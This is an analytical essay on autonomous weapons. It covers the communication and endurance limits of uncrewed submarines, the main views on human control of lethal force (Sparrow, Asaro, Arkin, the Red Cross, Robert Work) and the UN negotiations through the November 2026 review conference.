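How much endurance a submarine gains from having no crew depends on what powers it. A nuclear submarine's reactor can run for years and supply the power to make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, so food and the crew usually limit how long it can stay at sea. A diesel-electric submarine runs on batteries when submerged and has to come near the surface to recharge them, with or without a crew. Turner imagines silent, battery-powered vessels that never need to resupply or come up for air, but he doesn't explain how they would recharge.

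Small underwater vehicles run out of energy quickly. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reported that vehicles a person could launch by hand lasted a few hours at most, and that most of those that could run for more than a day weighed at least a ton. The council estimated that doubling a typical vehicle's range and endurance would multiply its mass and cost by about ten. Batteries have improved since then, but larger vehicles can still carry more of them.

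The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a battery-powered vessel that doubles its speed drains its battery about eight times as quickly, not counting what its sensors and computers use. It can wait outside a harbour for a long time, especially if it can settle on the seabed, but it would struggle to chase a warship.

The financial saving is also smallest for the vessels that would do the most fighting. The National Research Council thought uncrewed vehicles of up to a few tons could be much lighter and cheaper than crewed ones doing the same job. It expected much smaller savings from the largest vehicles, which carry heavy loads or travel very far. A full-sized torpedo weighs well over a tonne, so an uncrewed submarine that carries several for weeks would be in the largest group.

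A crewless vessel still needs people ashore. *The Rise of Autonomous Vehicles* (Galdorisi, 2016) cites US Air Force estimates that it took about 168 people to operate a Predator drone and 300 to operate the larger Global Hawk. An uncrewed submarine should need fewer during a mission, because it can't send back live video for analysts to watch. It would still need technicians, people to launch and recover it, and analysts to study its recordings afterwards. Counting only the crew removed from the submarine would therefore overstate the reduction in staff.

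The US Navy has found uncrewed vessels hard to buy. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes that as of March 2025 the Navy had researched robotic systems for decades with "limited success" in turning them into procurement programmes. One of its largest efforts, the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, suffered because the Navy fixed its requirements too early. Robotic vessels also had to compete for money with traditional ships and submarines, and frequent changes of leadership slowed reform. These are mostly failures of management, so they are weak evidence about whether an uncrewed submarine can do the job. GAO also notes that the Navy wants such vessels to complement, not replace, its crewed ships and submarines.

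### Why control is harder under water

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. As a rule of thumb, the distance in metres over which a radio signal falls to a little over a third of its strength is 250 divided by the square root of its frequency in hertz. That distance is 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, 1.8 metres at 20,000 hertz, and 29 metres at 76 hertz, which the US Navy once used to signal to submarines.

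The radio frequencies that reach deepest underwater carry only a few characters a minute, according to Turner. Messages go only from shore to submarine, because a transmitter for these frequencies needs an antenna many kilometres long.

Sound travels much further than radio under water but carries data slowly. The National Research Council put the best acoustic links of 2005 at about 10 kilobits a second, roughly a millionth of what it thought possible between a high-flying drone and a ground station. At that rate a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send, and a heavily compressed one of 50 kilobytes takes 40 seconds. The signal takes another 20 seconds to travel 30 kilometres. An enemy can also hear the transmission easily and work out where it came from.

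A cable carries far more data, and Canada has used remotely operated vehicles against mines since the mid-1990s, but the cable keeps the vehicle close to its operators. A nearby ship could send simple commands by sound instead. Turner's claim that nobody can control an underwater vehicle remotely without a physical link is therefore too strong, but it is close to true for a vessel hiding far from its own fleet.

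The vessel can also raise an antenna above the surface. In 2005, most underwater vehicles already had to come up periodically to fix their position by satellite, and the National Research Council pointed out that they could exchange large amounts of data with people then. But an enemy's radar might detect the antenna. A vessel that stays down has to estimate its position from its own movements, and Turner notes that the error grows with time.

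When jamming or hills cut off a ground robot, its operators try to restore the link. A submarine goes silent on purpose, because it is useful only while the enemy doesn't know where it is. Its commander may still be able to send a short order, such as "attack" or "return", but can't see what the vessel has found. The commander can therefore use the link to start or end a mission, but not to decide whether to sink a particular ship.

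A navy can leave an uncrewed submarine unarmed, let it fire only while it is in contact with a person, or, before it leaves port, give it authority to fire. The National Research Council didn't choose between these options in its 2005 chapter on naval missions. It listed attacking submarines "when appropriate" among the possible jobs of underwater vehicles, but didn't explain who would decide when an attack was appropriate. For armed surface boats it proposed a link to a human controller, and for aircraft it noted that the normal rules require a person to authorise the release of a weapon. Perhaps it assumed the same for underwater vehicles, although human authorisation is hardest to arrange for them.

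### Unarmed vessels

An unarmed vessel avoids the question of whether a person must approve each strike, and it can still do a lot of useful work. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a small underwater vehicle called REMUS searched the port of Umm Qasr for mines. This was the only wartime use of an underwater vehicle that the National Research Council cited. The council also proposed that submarines send out vehicles to map minefields before a fleet arrives, and that other vehicles place listening devices on the seabed or tag enemy submarines to make them easier to follow.

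The disadvantage of an unarmed vessel is delay. If it finds an enemy submarine, it has to report it, perhaps revealing itself, and then follow the submarine until someone else can attack. A slow vessel may lose the submarine before then. The delay matters much less for mapping mines, since most mines stay where they are.

### Firing only in contact

Galdorisi, a retired US Navy captain, insists that an operator must be in the loop before any uncrewed system fires. He wants the machine to give the operator the arguments for and against each shot, including its level of confidence about the target and who else the weapon might harm. He writes about uncrewed systems in general, and his most detailed examples are aircraft, which can send video to their operators.

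To get approval for a strike, an uncrewed submarine would often have to raise its antenna just before attacking, when it most needs to stay hidden. The target may also move while the operator decides. A ship at 20 knots covers about six kilometres in ten minutes. Requiring approval is therefore practical when the target is a ship at anchor, or when friendly vessels are close enough to relay messages. It works badly against another submarine, which may hear the exchange and leave or shoot first.

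People who want humans to decide each strike often allow an exception for self-defence. Galdorisi quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2015 that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but that forces attacked at machine speed need a machine to protect them. That exception is much harder to justify for an uncrewed submarine operating alone, because firing back would protect only equipment.

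Turner also argues that if an armed ship with civilians aboard fires on an uncrewed vessel, the navy can let the vessel be sunk without anyone on it dying, while it would be hard to ask a submarine's crew to accept being sunk. He presents this as an advantage of autonomous vessels, but it also supports requiring a person to approve each shot, since a vessel with no crew to protect can hold its fire until it reaches someone. The navy would have to decide whether waiting was worth the risk of losing an expensive vessel and its secrets.

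### Authority given before departure

Turner would let the vessel fire without contact. He proposes that programmers build the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement into its software, which the navy would test before departure. The vessel would then fire only if an attack met the legal threshold. Fear, anger and pressure from comrades would not affect it, which he thinks would make autonomous warfare "legally cleaner" than warfare today.

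Turner's evidence for this is thin. He points out that Canadian warships have had automatic defences since the 1990s, but those shoot at incoming missiles, and a crew is aboard to switch them off. He also cites Tesla's safety figures, which concern driving and come from a company that profits from selling the cars. Neither example shows whether software can judge if the military value of sinking a ship justifies the deaths of civilians aboard. Turner treats the legality of an attack as a yes-or-no question that programmers can settle in advance, but proportionality depends on facts that may become known only when the vessel is at sea.

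He is right that there are usually fewer civilians and buildings around a target at sea than in a city, but this depends on the place. He suggests that a navy station armed vessels at the mouth of Kola Bay, near the Russian Northern Fleet's base at Severomorsk, where they could do enormous damage if activated. An activation code is short enough to reach a submerged vessel. But merchant ships and fishing boats also use the bay to reach Murmansk. The officer who sent the code couldn't see which ships were passing, so the vessel's software would have to distinguish civilian ships from military targets.

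Authority given in port can also go out of date. A government might agree to a ceasefire, or the enemy might start using a ferry to evacuate civilians, while the vessel is too deep to receive the news. Navigation errors matter too, because an order to attack warships in a certain area is safe only if the vessel can determine whether it is inside that area.

A navy could reduce the danger by making the authority expire after, say, three days unless the vessel receives a renewal code. A ten-character code would take only a few minutes to send, even at the slow rates Turner describes. A vessel that missed the code would hold its fire, as it would if it needed approval for each shot and couldn't reach anyone. The enemy might escape, but a vessel that hadn't heard about a ceasefire would keep fighting for three days at most.

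## The view that a person must control each use of force

Many people object to giving a machine orders to use force, even though an expiry date would limit the damage an uncrewed submarine could do with outdated orders. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, says that no machine should ever be able to decide if a person lives or dies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and the International Committee of the Red Cross also want new rules on autonomous weapons.

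Some people who hold this view want a person to approve every shot, while others would accept a person's well-informed decision to send a weapon out. The Red Cross would apply different rules to weapons that target people and weapons that target objects.

### Approval of every shot

The strictest version of the view requires a person to decide on every attack. Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms company Rheinmetall, holds this position, although his company builds ground robots. He says a human should always have the last word on whether to shoot. The German news site inSüdthüringen reports that he calls this his company's ethical approach, says NATO customers want it too, and favours worldwide UN rules that would bar artificial intelligence from deciding on the use of armed force.

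This does Rheinmetall little harm as long as its customers want the same thing, and a worldwide rule would also bind its competitors. Still, he is asking for a limit on what his own company could sell. Myung Ho Yoo of Samsung took the same view of the Korean sentry gun.

Marius Pletsch, of a German pacifist organisation, also wants UN limits. He told inSüdthüringen that robots could be useful for rescuing the wounded and clearing mines, but that companies seem to show off these uses to calm the public while they work on arming the vehicles.

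A rule that a person must approve every shot is easy to state. An investigator can find out whether someone pressed a button, though not whether that person thought about it first. But without exceptions, the rule would forbid the automatic mode of Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles when there may be only seconds left, so Robert Work and others who want people to make lethal decisions allow an exception for self-defence.

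### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, calling for such control over each individual attack. In later papers, it said this requires a predictable and reliable weapon, a user who understands both the weapon and the place where it will operate, a person able to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the result.

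Controlling each use of force may not require a person to approve every shot, because one attack can include many shots. When an artillery battery fires 40 shells at a supply depot, nobody approves each shell separately. Similarly, a commander who sends six robots into a valley for two hours to attack tanks might have meaningful control without seeing any of the targets. This would be more plausible if scouts had just checked the valley, the army had tested the software on similar ground, and the commander could call the robots back. If the commander instead sent the same robots into a whole province for a month, it would be hard to say that anyone controlled what they attacked.

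Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to make the idea more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. If a school bus drives into the valley, the robots should hold their fire for the same reason the commander would.
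- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An operator who approves every shot can still fail the tracing condition, for example by pressing "yes" whenever the screen shows a red box without knowing what makes the software draw one.

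The phrase is popular partly because it is as vague as "keep a human in the loop". The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement when the UN experts negotiated their report of September 2026. This fits American policy, which does not require a person to approve every shot.

### The Red Cross position

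The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others. It repeated this position in November 2026, according to Anews.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Red Cross contrasts this with a bullet, which follows a predictable path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Its 2021 position opposed weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The Red Cross gave no figure for "sufficiently", so a government could still argue that its own weapon meets the standard.

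For the weapons it would restrict, the Red Cross suggested limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. For instance, it would keep the weapons away from civilians and have them supervised by someone who can switch them off in time.

There are practical reasons for treating people and objects differently. A tank is a military object wherever it is, and software may be able to recognise it by its shape. A fighter may be captured or wounded within an hour and still look much the same to a camera. The moral difference is less clear, because a robot that attacks only tanks will kill the people inside them.

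Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

Applied to weapons described earlier, these rules would give different answers to the question of whether an army may use them.

| Weapon | Approval of every shot | Meaningful human control | Red Cross position |
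|---|---|---|---|
| Robot whose operator fires its gun by radio | Yes | Yes, if the operator can see enough | Yes, because it is not an autonomous weapon |
| Six robots that attack tanks in one valley for two hours | No | Yes, if the commander knows the valley and the software | Yes, under supervision and away from civilians |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Only with an exception for self-defence | Yes | Yes, within limits |
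| Sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone in a border zone | No | Disputed | No |
| Submarine that may sink warships for three weeks while out of contact | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene |

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about blame. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom it could try when there is no pilot.

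Sparrow argues that the programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong target, and if it learns from experience they could not have foreseen everything it would do. The commander took a risk by sending the machine, but did not order this attack and could not control it. Sparrow thinks blaming the commander would be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. He concludes that nobody is responsible, and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong, because an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act on their own but whom we cannot fully hold to account.

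Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander remains liable for the decision to send the weapon. They argue that a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will attack should not release it near people, just as a gunner should not shell a village without finding out who is there. They also object that Sparrow's machine differs too much from real ones for his argument to apply to them. In their view, software that mistakes a bus for a tank has malfunctioned, so there is no need to ask whether it chose to attack the bus.

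The reply works better for moral blame than for criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A court could convict a commander who knew that the software could not tell buses from tanks and sent the robots into traffic anyway, though probably not one who relied on an honest but mistaken test report. The rules that make commanders liable for crimes by their troops don't help much either, because they apply only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one.

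But crewed weapons leave the same gap in responsibility. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Investigators could at least identify the people involved and examine their mistakes. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, the mistakes might be spread among the engineers who chose the training images, the officials who approved the tests and the officer who sent the weapon out, and none of them might have done anything bad enough to punish.

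A government could narrow this gap without requiring a person to approve every shot. It could name one officer who must answer for each deployment and make that officer liable for carelessness as well as intent. Sparrow might still call this unfair to an officer who could not foresee what the machine would do, but that officer would have a strong reason to refuse to send it. The argument therefore supports prohibiting unpredictable weapons, as the Red Cross wants, more than it supports requiring a person to approve every shot. The government also remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, whichever individual is to blame.

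### Whether killing requires human judgement

Sparrow's argument would lose much of its force if courts found someone to punish. Peter Asaro's argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) would not. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary, and violates that person's rights, unless someone has considered whether the killing is justified.
2. To consider this, one must understand what a human life is worth, interpret the situation and weigh reasons that no rule fully captures.
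3. A machine can sort sensor data into categories, but it does none of these things.
4. Armies should therefore not hand the decision to kill over to machines.

Asaro compares using force without human control to holding a trial without a judge. He argues that we would object to a machine that convicted people, even if it were usually right, because defendants are entitled to have a person consider their case. Türk similarly argues that machines can't understand the value of human life or assess context as people can.

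Soldiers have long killed people whom nobody considered individually, which is a difficulty for Asaro's argument. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates and may never learn who was there. If each victim is entitled to individual consideration, then by Asaro's argument most shelling is wrong, as are autonomous weapons. But if an officer need only consider the place and the likely victims, a commander who sends robots into a valley may have done that too.

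Asaro could answer that the artillery officer decides on one attack at a particular place and time, while the robots' commander lets the software choose where and when each attack happens. That difference is real, but it shrinks as the area and period get smaller. A commander whose order covers one crossroads for five minutes decides almost as much as the artillery officer does, at least if no one else is likely to pass.

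If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, someone who accepts Asaro's argument also has to say that an army should use the soldiers anyway, so that a person considers each killing. Some people accept this, but it would be harder to explain to the family of a civilian whom the soldiers shot and the machine would not have.

Asaro's argument doesn't apply when no person is the target. Phalanx, for example, shoots at missiles, and a crewless tank that attacks another crewless tank destroys only equipment unless someone is nearby. If armies do take crews out of their vehicles, more possible targets will have no one inside, and the argument will apply to fewer attacks.

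### Mines and defensive guns

Opponents of new rules point out that armed forces have used mines for generations, and guns like Phalanx for decades, without a person approving each use of force. They argue that if these weapons are acceptable, a robot that can at least tell a tank from a tractor should be too.

Many governments decided that some of these weapons were unacceptable. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person approaches or touches them. It does not ban similar explosives that a soldier sets off by hand while watching the target, or mines meant for vehicles. The Red Cross draws a similar line between people and vehicles. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared Russia.

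Many people accept defensive guns because of how navies use them. Phalanx fires at fast objects over the sea, from a ship whose crew can turn it off. This is good evidence against requiring a person to approve every shot, but weak evidence for allowing a robot to roam through a town, where it may meet people, buses and ambulances. Existing practice therefore fits the Red Cross position better than either banning or allowing all autonomous weapons.

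### Surrendering to a machine

Pletsch gives the example of a soldier who wants to surrender to a robotic tank. The tank doesn't recognise this and shoots him. A human gunner might make the same mistake, but the soldier could shout, wave a shirt or do something else that the gunner would understand without training. Software may recognise only the gestures its designers thought of.

The usual reply is that soldiers using many lawful weapons can't accept a surrender. An artillery crew ten miles away will not see a white flag, and the law of war does not require an army to offer its enemies a chance to surrender before each attack. The First Additional Protocol forbids attacks on someone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight.

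The words "should recognise" matter because a soldier in the robot's place, 50 metres away, could notice raised hands. If the army could excuse the shooting because the software had no way to notice them, it could escape the duty by buying worse software. It makes more sense to judge the robot by what a careful soldier could have seen from its position. An army that can't meet this standard should keep the robot away from people who might surrender to it, or have an operator decide when to fire.

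Remote operation already deals with much of the problem. The drone operators of the Ukrainian unit NC-13 understood the Russians' cardboard sign without any designer having to foresee it. A soldier who suspects a fake surrender may shoot to save his life, but a crewless vehicle can wait, because an army that lets it approach someone pretending to surrender risks only the vehicle. Its designers could also program it to fire only at people who are shooting, although that would make it less useful against soldiers advancing with their rifles lowered.

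Limiting a weapon to targeting objects reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A tank crew may surrender by opening the hatches and turning the gun away, and software that identifies tanks by their outline may not detect this. Removing the crew makes less difference at sea. A submerged crew can hardly surrender to a torpedo, whether or not the submarine that fired it is crewed. After a sinking, the law requires navies to do what they can to find and rescue survivors. An uncrewed submarine has no room for survivors and might reveal its own position by reporting theirs, but crewed submarines often face the same difficulty.

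### From the first talks to the vote of October 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a ban, says India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly used the consensus rule to stop treaty negotiations.

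Support for a treaty grew elsewhere. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement. That October, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026, according to another Human Rights Watch (2024) article.

A month later the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. The resolution asked for a report on governments' views. Similar resolutions got 161 votes in 2024 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations, a much stronger step than a report, so support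 was almost the same as three years earlier.

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The article adds that North Korea had just boasted of a torpedo system with artificial intelligence. The American position has hardened since 2023, when the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. India opposed it in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the 163 states that supported this one have not committed themselves to any particular limit.

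The convention's expert group finished three years of work in September 2026. It was supposed to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. This meant it could suggest what an agreement might contain without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus, but Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final text significantly watered down.

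### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. According to the Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the chair wanted two years to negotiate a binding protocol; Britain, Germany and France wanted negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding; and the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding text. Russia had not stated its position publicly.

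More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine relies heavily on armed robots but was still among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate". "Consider and formulate" came from the expert group's old mandate, so the change would have had the group carry on much as before. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

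On Friday and into the night, the supporters of a treaty gave up one demand after another. They first accepted a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three neither was in the draft.

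The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal status, which may be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. She has a point, since the group must now produce an instrument, not just a list of elements for one. But the agreement doesn't require the instrument to prohibit or restrict anything, and the states that resisted binding rules in November can block them again in 2028. Unless those governments change their minds, a binding protocol under this convention is unlikely.

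Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines. They could do this without Russian or American consent, but the resulting treaty would not bind either country.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The Red Cross says the law doesn't adequately address the particular risks of these weapons.

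There is a good case for the American, Russian and Israeli position. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. It is already illegal to send a robot that can't tell a bus from a tank to attack vehicles on a busy road. A ban might lead to more civilian deaths if robots can tell them apart better than soldiers can. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must also check whether a new weapon would break the law before they adopt it. And a government that ignores the present rules would probably ignore new ones.

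Suppose that the six robots in the valley destroy eleven tanks and one school bus between 4:00 and 6:00. The duty to take precautions falls on whoever planned or decided on the attack, and the protocol defines attacks simply as acts of violence against the enemy. The two hours could count as one attack, which the commander planned and is answerable for, or as twelve attacks that nobody decided on. The protocol doesn't specify which reading is right, or how large an area and how long a period one decision can cover. Existing law clearly applies to the case but leaves this disputed question open. The limits on area and duration that the Red Cross proposes would help to settle it.

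For weapons that target people, however, the Red Cross wants to change the law as well as clarify it. Existing law would probably allow an army to use a weapon whose software could reliably recognise enemy fighters and hold its fire when they surrendered or were wounded. The Red Cross would still prohibit it. Whether that is a good idea depends on arguments like Asaro's, because the Geneva Conventions don't settle the question.

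Governments have added specific rules to the general ones before. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though the law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Blinding lasers were easier to ban, though, because they are a distinct type of weapon that few armies badly wanted, while autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to tanks, submarines, drones and guns.

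The duty to review new weapons is a limited safeguard because each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol that contains this duty, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A new treaty would also be hard to verify. As with the Korean sentry gun, an armed robot that needs approval to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. At the September talks, Turkey insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code, according to a United Nations transcript. Other governments would probably also refuse to let foreign inspectors read their weapons' software. Investigators might find it easier to prove afterwards that a robot had operated in a town for three days than that nobody had approved its shots.

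Some of the resistance to a treaty has little to do with whether existing law is adequate. The United States voted against a separate UN resolution on military artificial intelligence in 2025, saying the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that objects to global governance itself would oppose a treaty even if it agreed that the law was unclear.

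Løvold reports that one draft in Geneva would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. If everyone agreed on what that law means, governments that consider it sufficient could have accepted a binding restatement with little to lose. They may have feared that the wording would support a stricter reading than their own. That is an understandable reason to resist, but it would mean that governments disagree about what existing law requires.

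## The view that machines may choose targets within set limits

Some officers and defence officials think a person only needs to decide what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and that the weapon can then pick individual targets by itself. On this view, a commander who sends six robots into a valley from 4:00 to 6:00 has already made the decision that needs a human, and nobody has to approve each strike.

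Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, holds this view, although he said in 2015 that only humans should decide to use lethal force. Work (2021) argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that switching on an autonomous weapon is such a decision. He points out that American weapons have steered themselves to targets since 1943, when aircraft began dropping a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small explosives over a group of armoured vehicles, and each one picks a vehicle and attacks it.

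The Pentagon has also declined to field a weapon of this kind. After the Gulf War of 1991 it developed LOCAAS, a flying weapon that could travel 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. That area is about 2,600 times the 15 acres that a CBU-105 can cover. LOCAAS did well in tests, but defence leaders feared that it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. Work takes the decision as a sign that the American military can restrain itself. The case also suggests that limits on area and time matter a great deal.

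### Speed

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 15 kilometres in about 50 seconds. If a ship detects twelve at that distance, an operator who must approve each shot has about four seconds per missile, and less once the time the ship's defences need to reach them is included. Work notes that the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s for raids that would overwhelm their operators, and that both can quickly return to human control.

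He makes a similar point about attacks on the ground. The CBU-105's explosives strike within seconds of their release, so requiring approval for each would take 40 operators. He adds that nobody demands this of unguided weapons, and that a strict rule might push commanders back to them, which would harm more civilians. This is a good argument against requiring approval of every shot, but a weaker one against requiring meaningful control over each attack, since a person chose the group of vehicles before the bomb released anything.

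Speed matters in some tank battles too. Two tanks that meet at a road junction may have only a few seconds to fire, and a crewless one that had to wait for approval over a radio link would often lose. But its army would lose only a machine, and an attacking army can often choose when to fight. A robot hunting for parked fuel lorries does not need to fire within seconds. Speed is rarely the problem for submarines, since a torpedo can take minutes to reach its target. The reason to give an uncrewed submarine authority to fire is that it is out of contact.

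### An enemy who will not hold back

If an invader's tanks fire without a person's approval while the defender's tanks have to wait for it, the defender may lose more tanks, and perhaps the war, because it followed a rule that the invader ignored. A government has a duty to protect its citizens, so it can reasonably question whether to accept that disadvantage.

American officials have used this argument for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, goes further and accuses competitors, without giving examples, of already using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

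Even if the accusation is true, an army still has a duty to spare civilians when the other side breaks that duty, because the civilians are not to blame. The argument can therefore justify only weapons that an army could use lawfully anyway.

An army can defend against enemy robots without building the same weapons. It can jam them, deceive them with decoys or shoot them with automatic guns that attack only machines. Even the Red Cross would allow such guns under supervision. An enemy's robots are therefore a better reason to build automatic defences than to build a weapon that hunts soldiers.

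The argument applies equally to every government that fears a rival. If each one follows it, all of them may end up with weapons that none would have wanted if the others had held back. Governments make arms treaties to avoid this outcome, but a rival could cheat on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons by changing a software setting. A government therefore has a fair reason not to give up these weapons alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse to negotiate limits that would also bind its rivals.

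### Frightened soldiers and careful robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that soldiers should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

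Arkin thinks a robot would have several advantages over human soldiers. It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. People under stress tend to force what they see into the pattern they expect, and he thinks designers could keep software from doing this. A robot could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and report crimes it saw soldiers commit.

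He designed a piece of software called an ethical governor, which sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It works roughly as follows:

1. The governor checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. If any prohibition applies, the robot may not fire.
2. It then checks whether the robot's orders actually require the attack. If they don't, the robot may not fire either.
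3. If the attack passes both checks, the governor compares the expected civilian harm with the military importance of the target, and looks for a weapon and firing position that would do less harm.
4. If it finds no acceptable way to attack, the robot holds its fire.

Arkin claims only that such a robot could do better than human soldiers, not that it would be perfect. He had in mind robots working alongside soldiers on limited jobs, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He has also supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can do better than human soldiers, so his argument gives little support to an army that wants to use them now.

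The governor's main weakness is that it depends on other software to identify what is around the robot. It can apply the rule against shooting a surrendering soldier only if the robot has recognised the surrender. Arkin tested the governor in simulations, which can show that the rules work on correct information but not that a robot in a smoky street would have correct information.

Arkin also compares the robot with a frightened soldier at the scene, but an army that has removed the crew can use a remote operator instead. An operator in a shelter miles away doesn't have to shoot first to stay alive. Arkin's best reason for trusting the machine, that it doesn't need to protect itself, is therefore mostly a reason for taking people out of the vehicle. Remote operators can still be angry, tired or careless, so software might outperform them, but by less than the comparison with soldiers suggests.

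An army could also use the software as a check on the operator. The weapon would fire only if the operator approved the attack and the governor found no prohibition. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published, several targeting experts hope for something similar, such as a tool that compares proposed targets with public maps and flags anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would catch some human mistakes without letting the machine choose the target, but it wouldn't help when the link is down or there are only seconds to decide.

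Work offers some evidence for Arkin's side. According to an analysis he cites of the war in Afghanistan, about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces resulted from misidentified targets, and people made most of those misidentifications. But people also did nearly all of the identifying, so the figure doesn't show that machines would make fewer mistakes. Work also mentions the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames the overloaded commanders and thinks better software for combining the ship's data might have prevented the mistake. Such software would inform a person, so it is compatible with requiring that person's approval.

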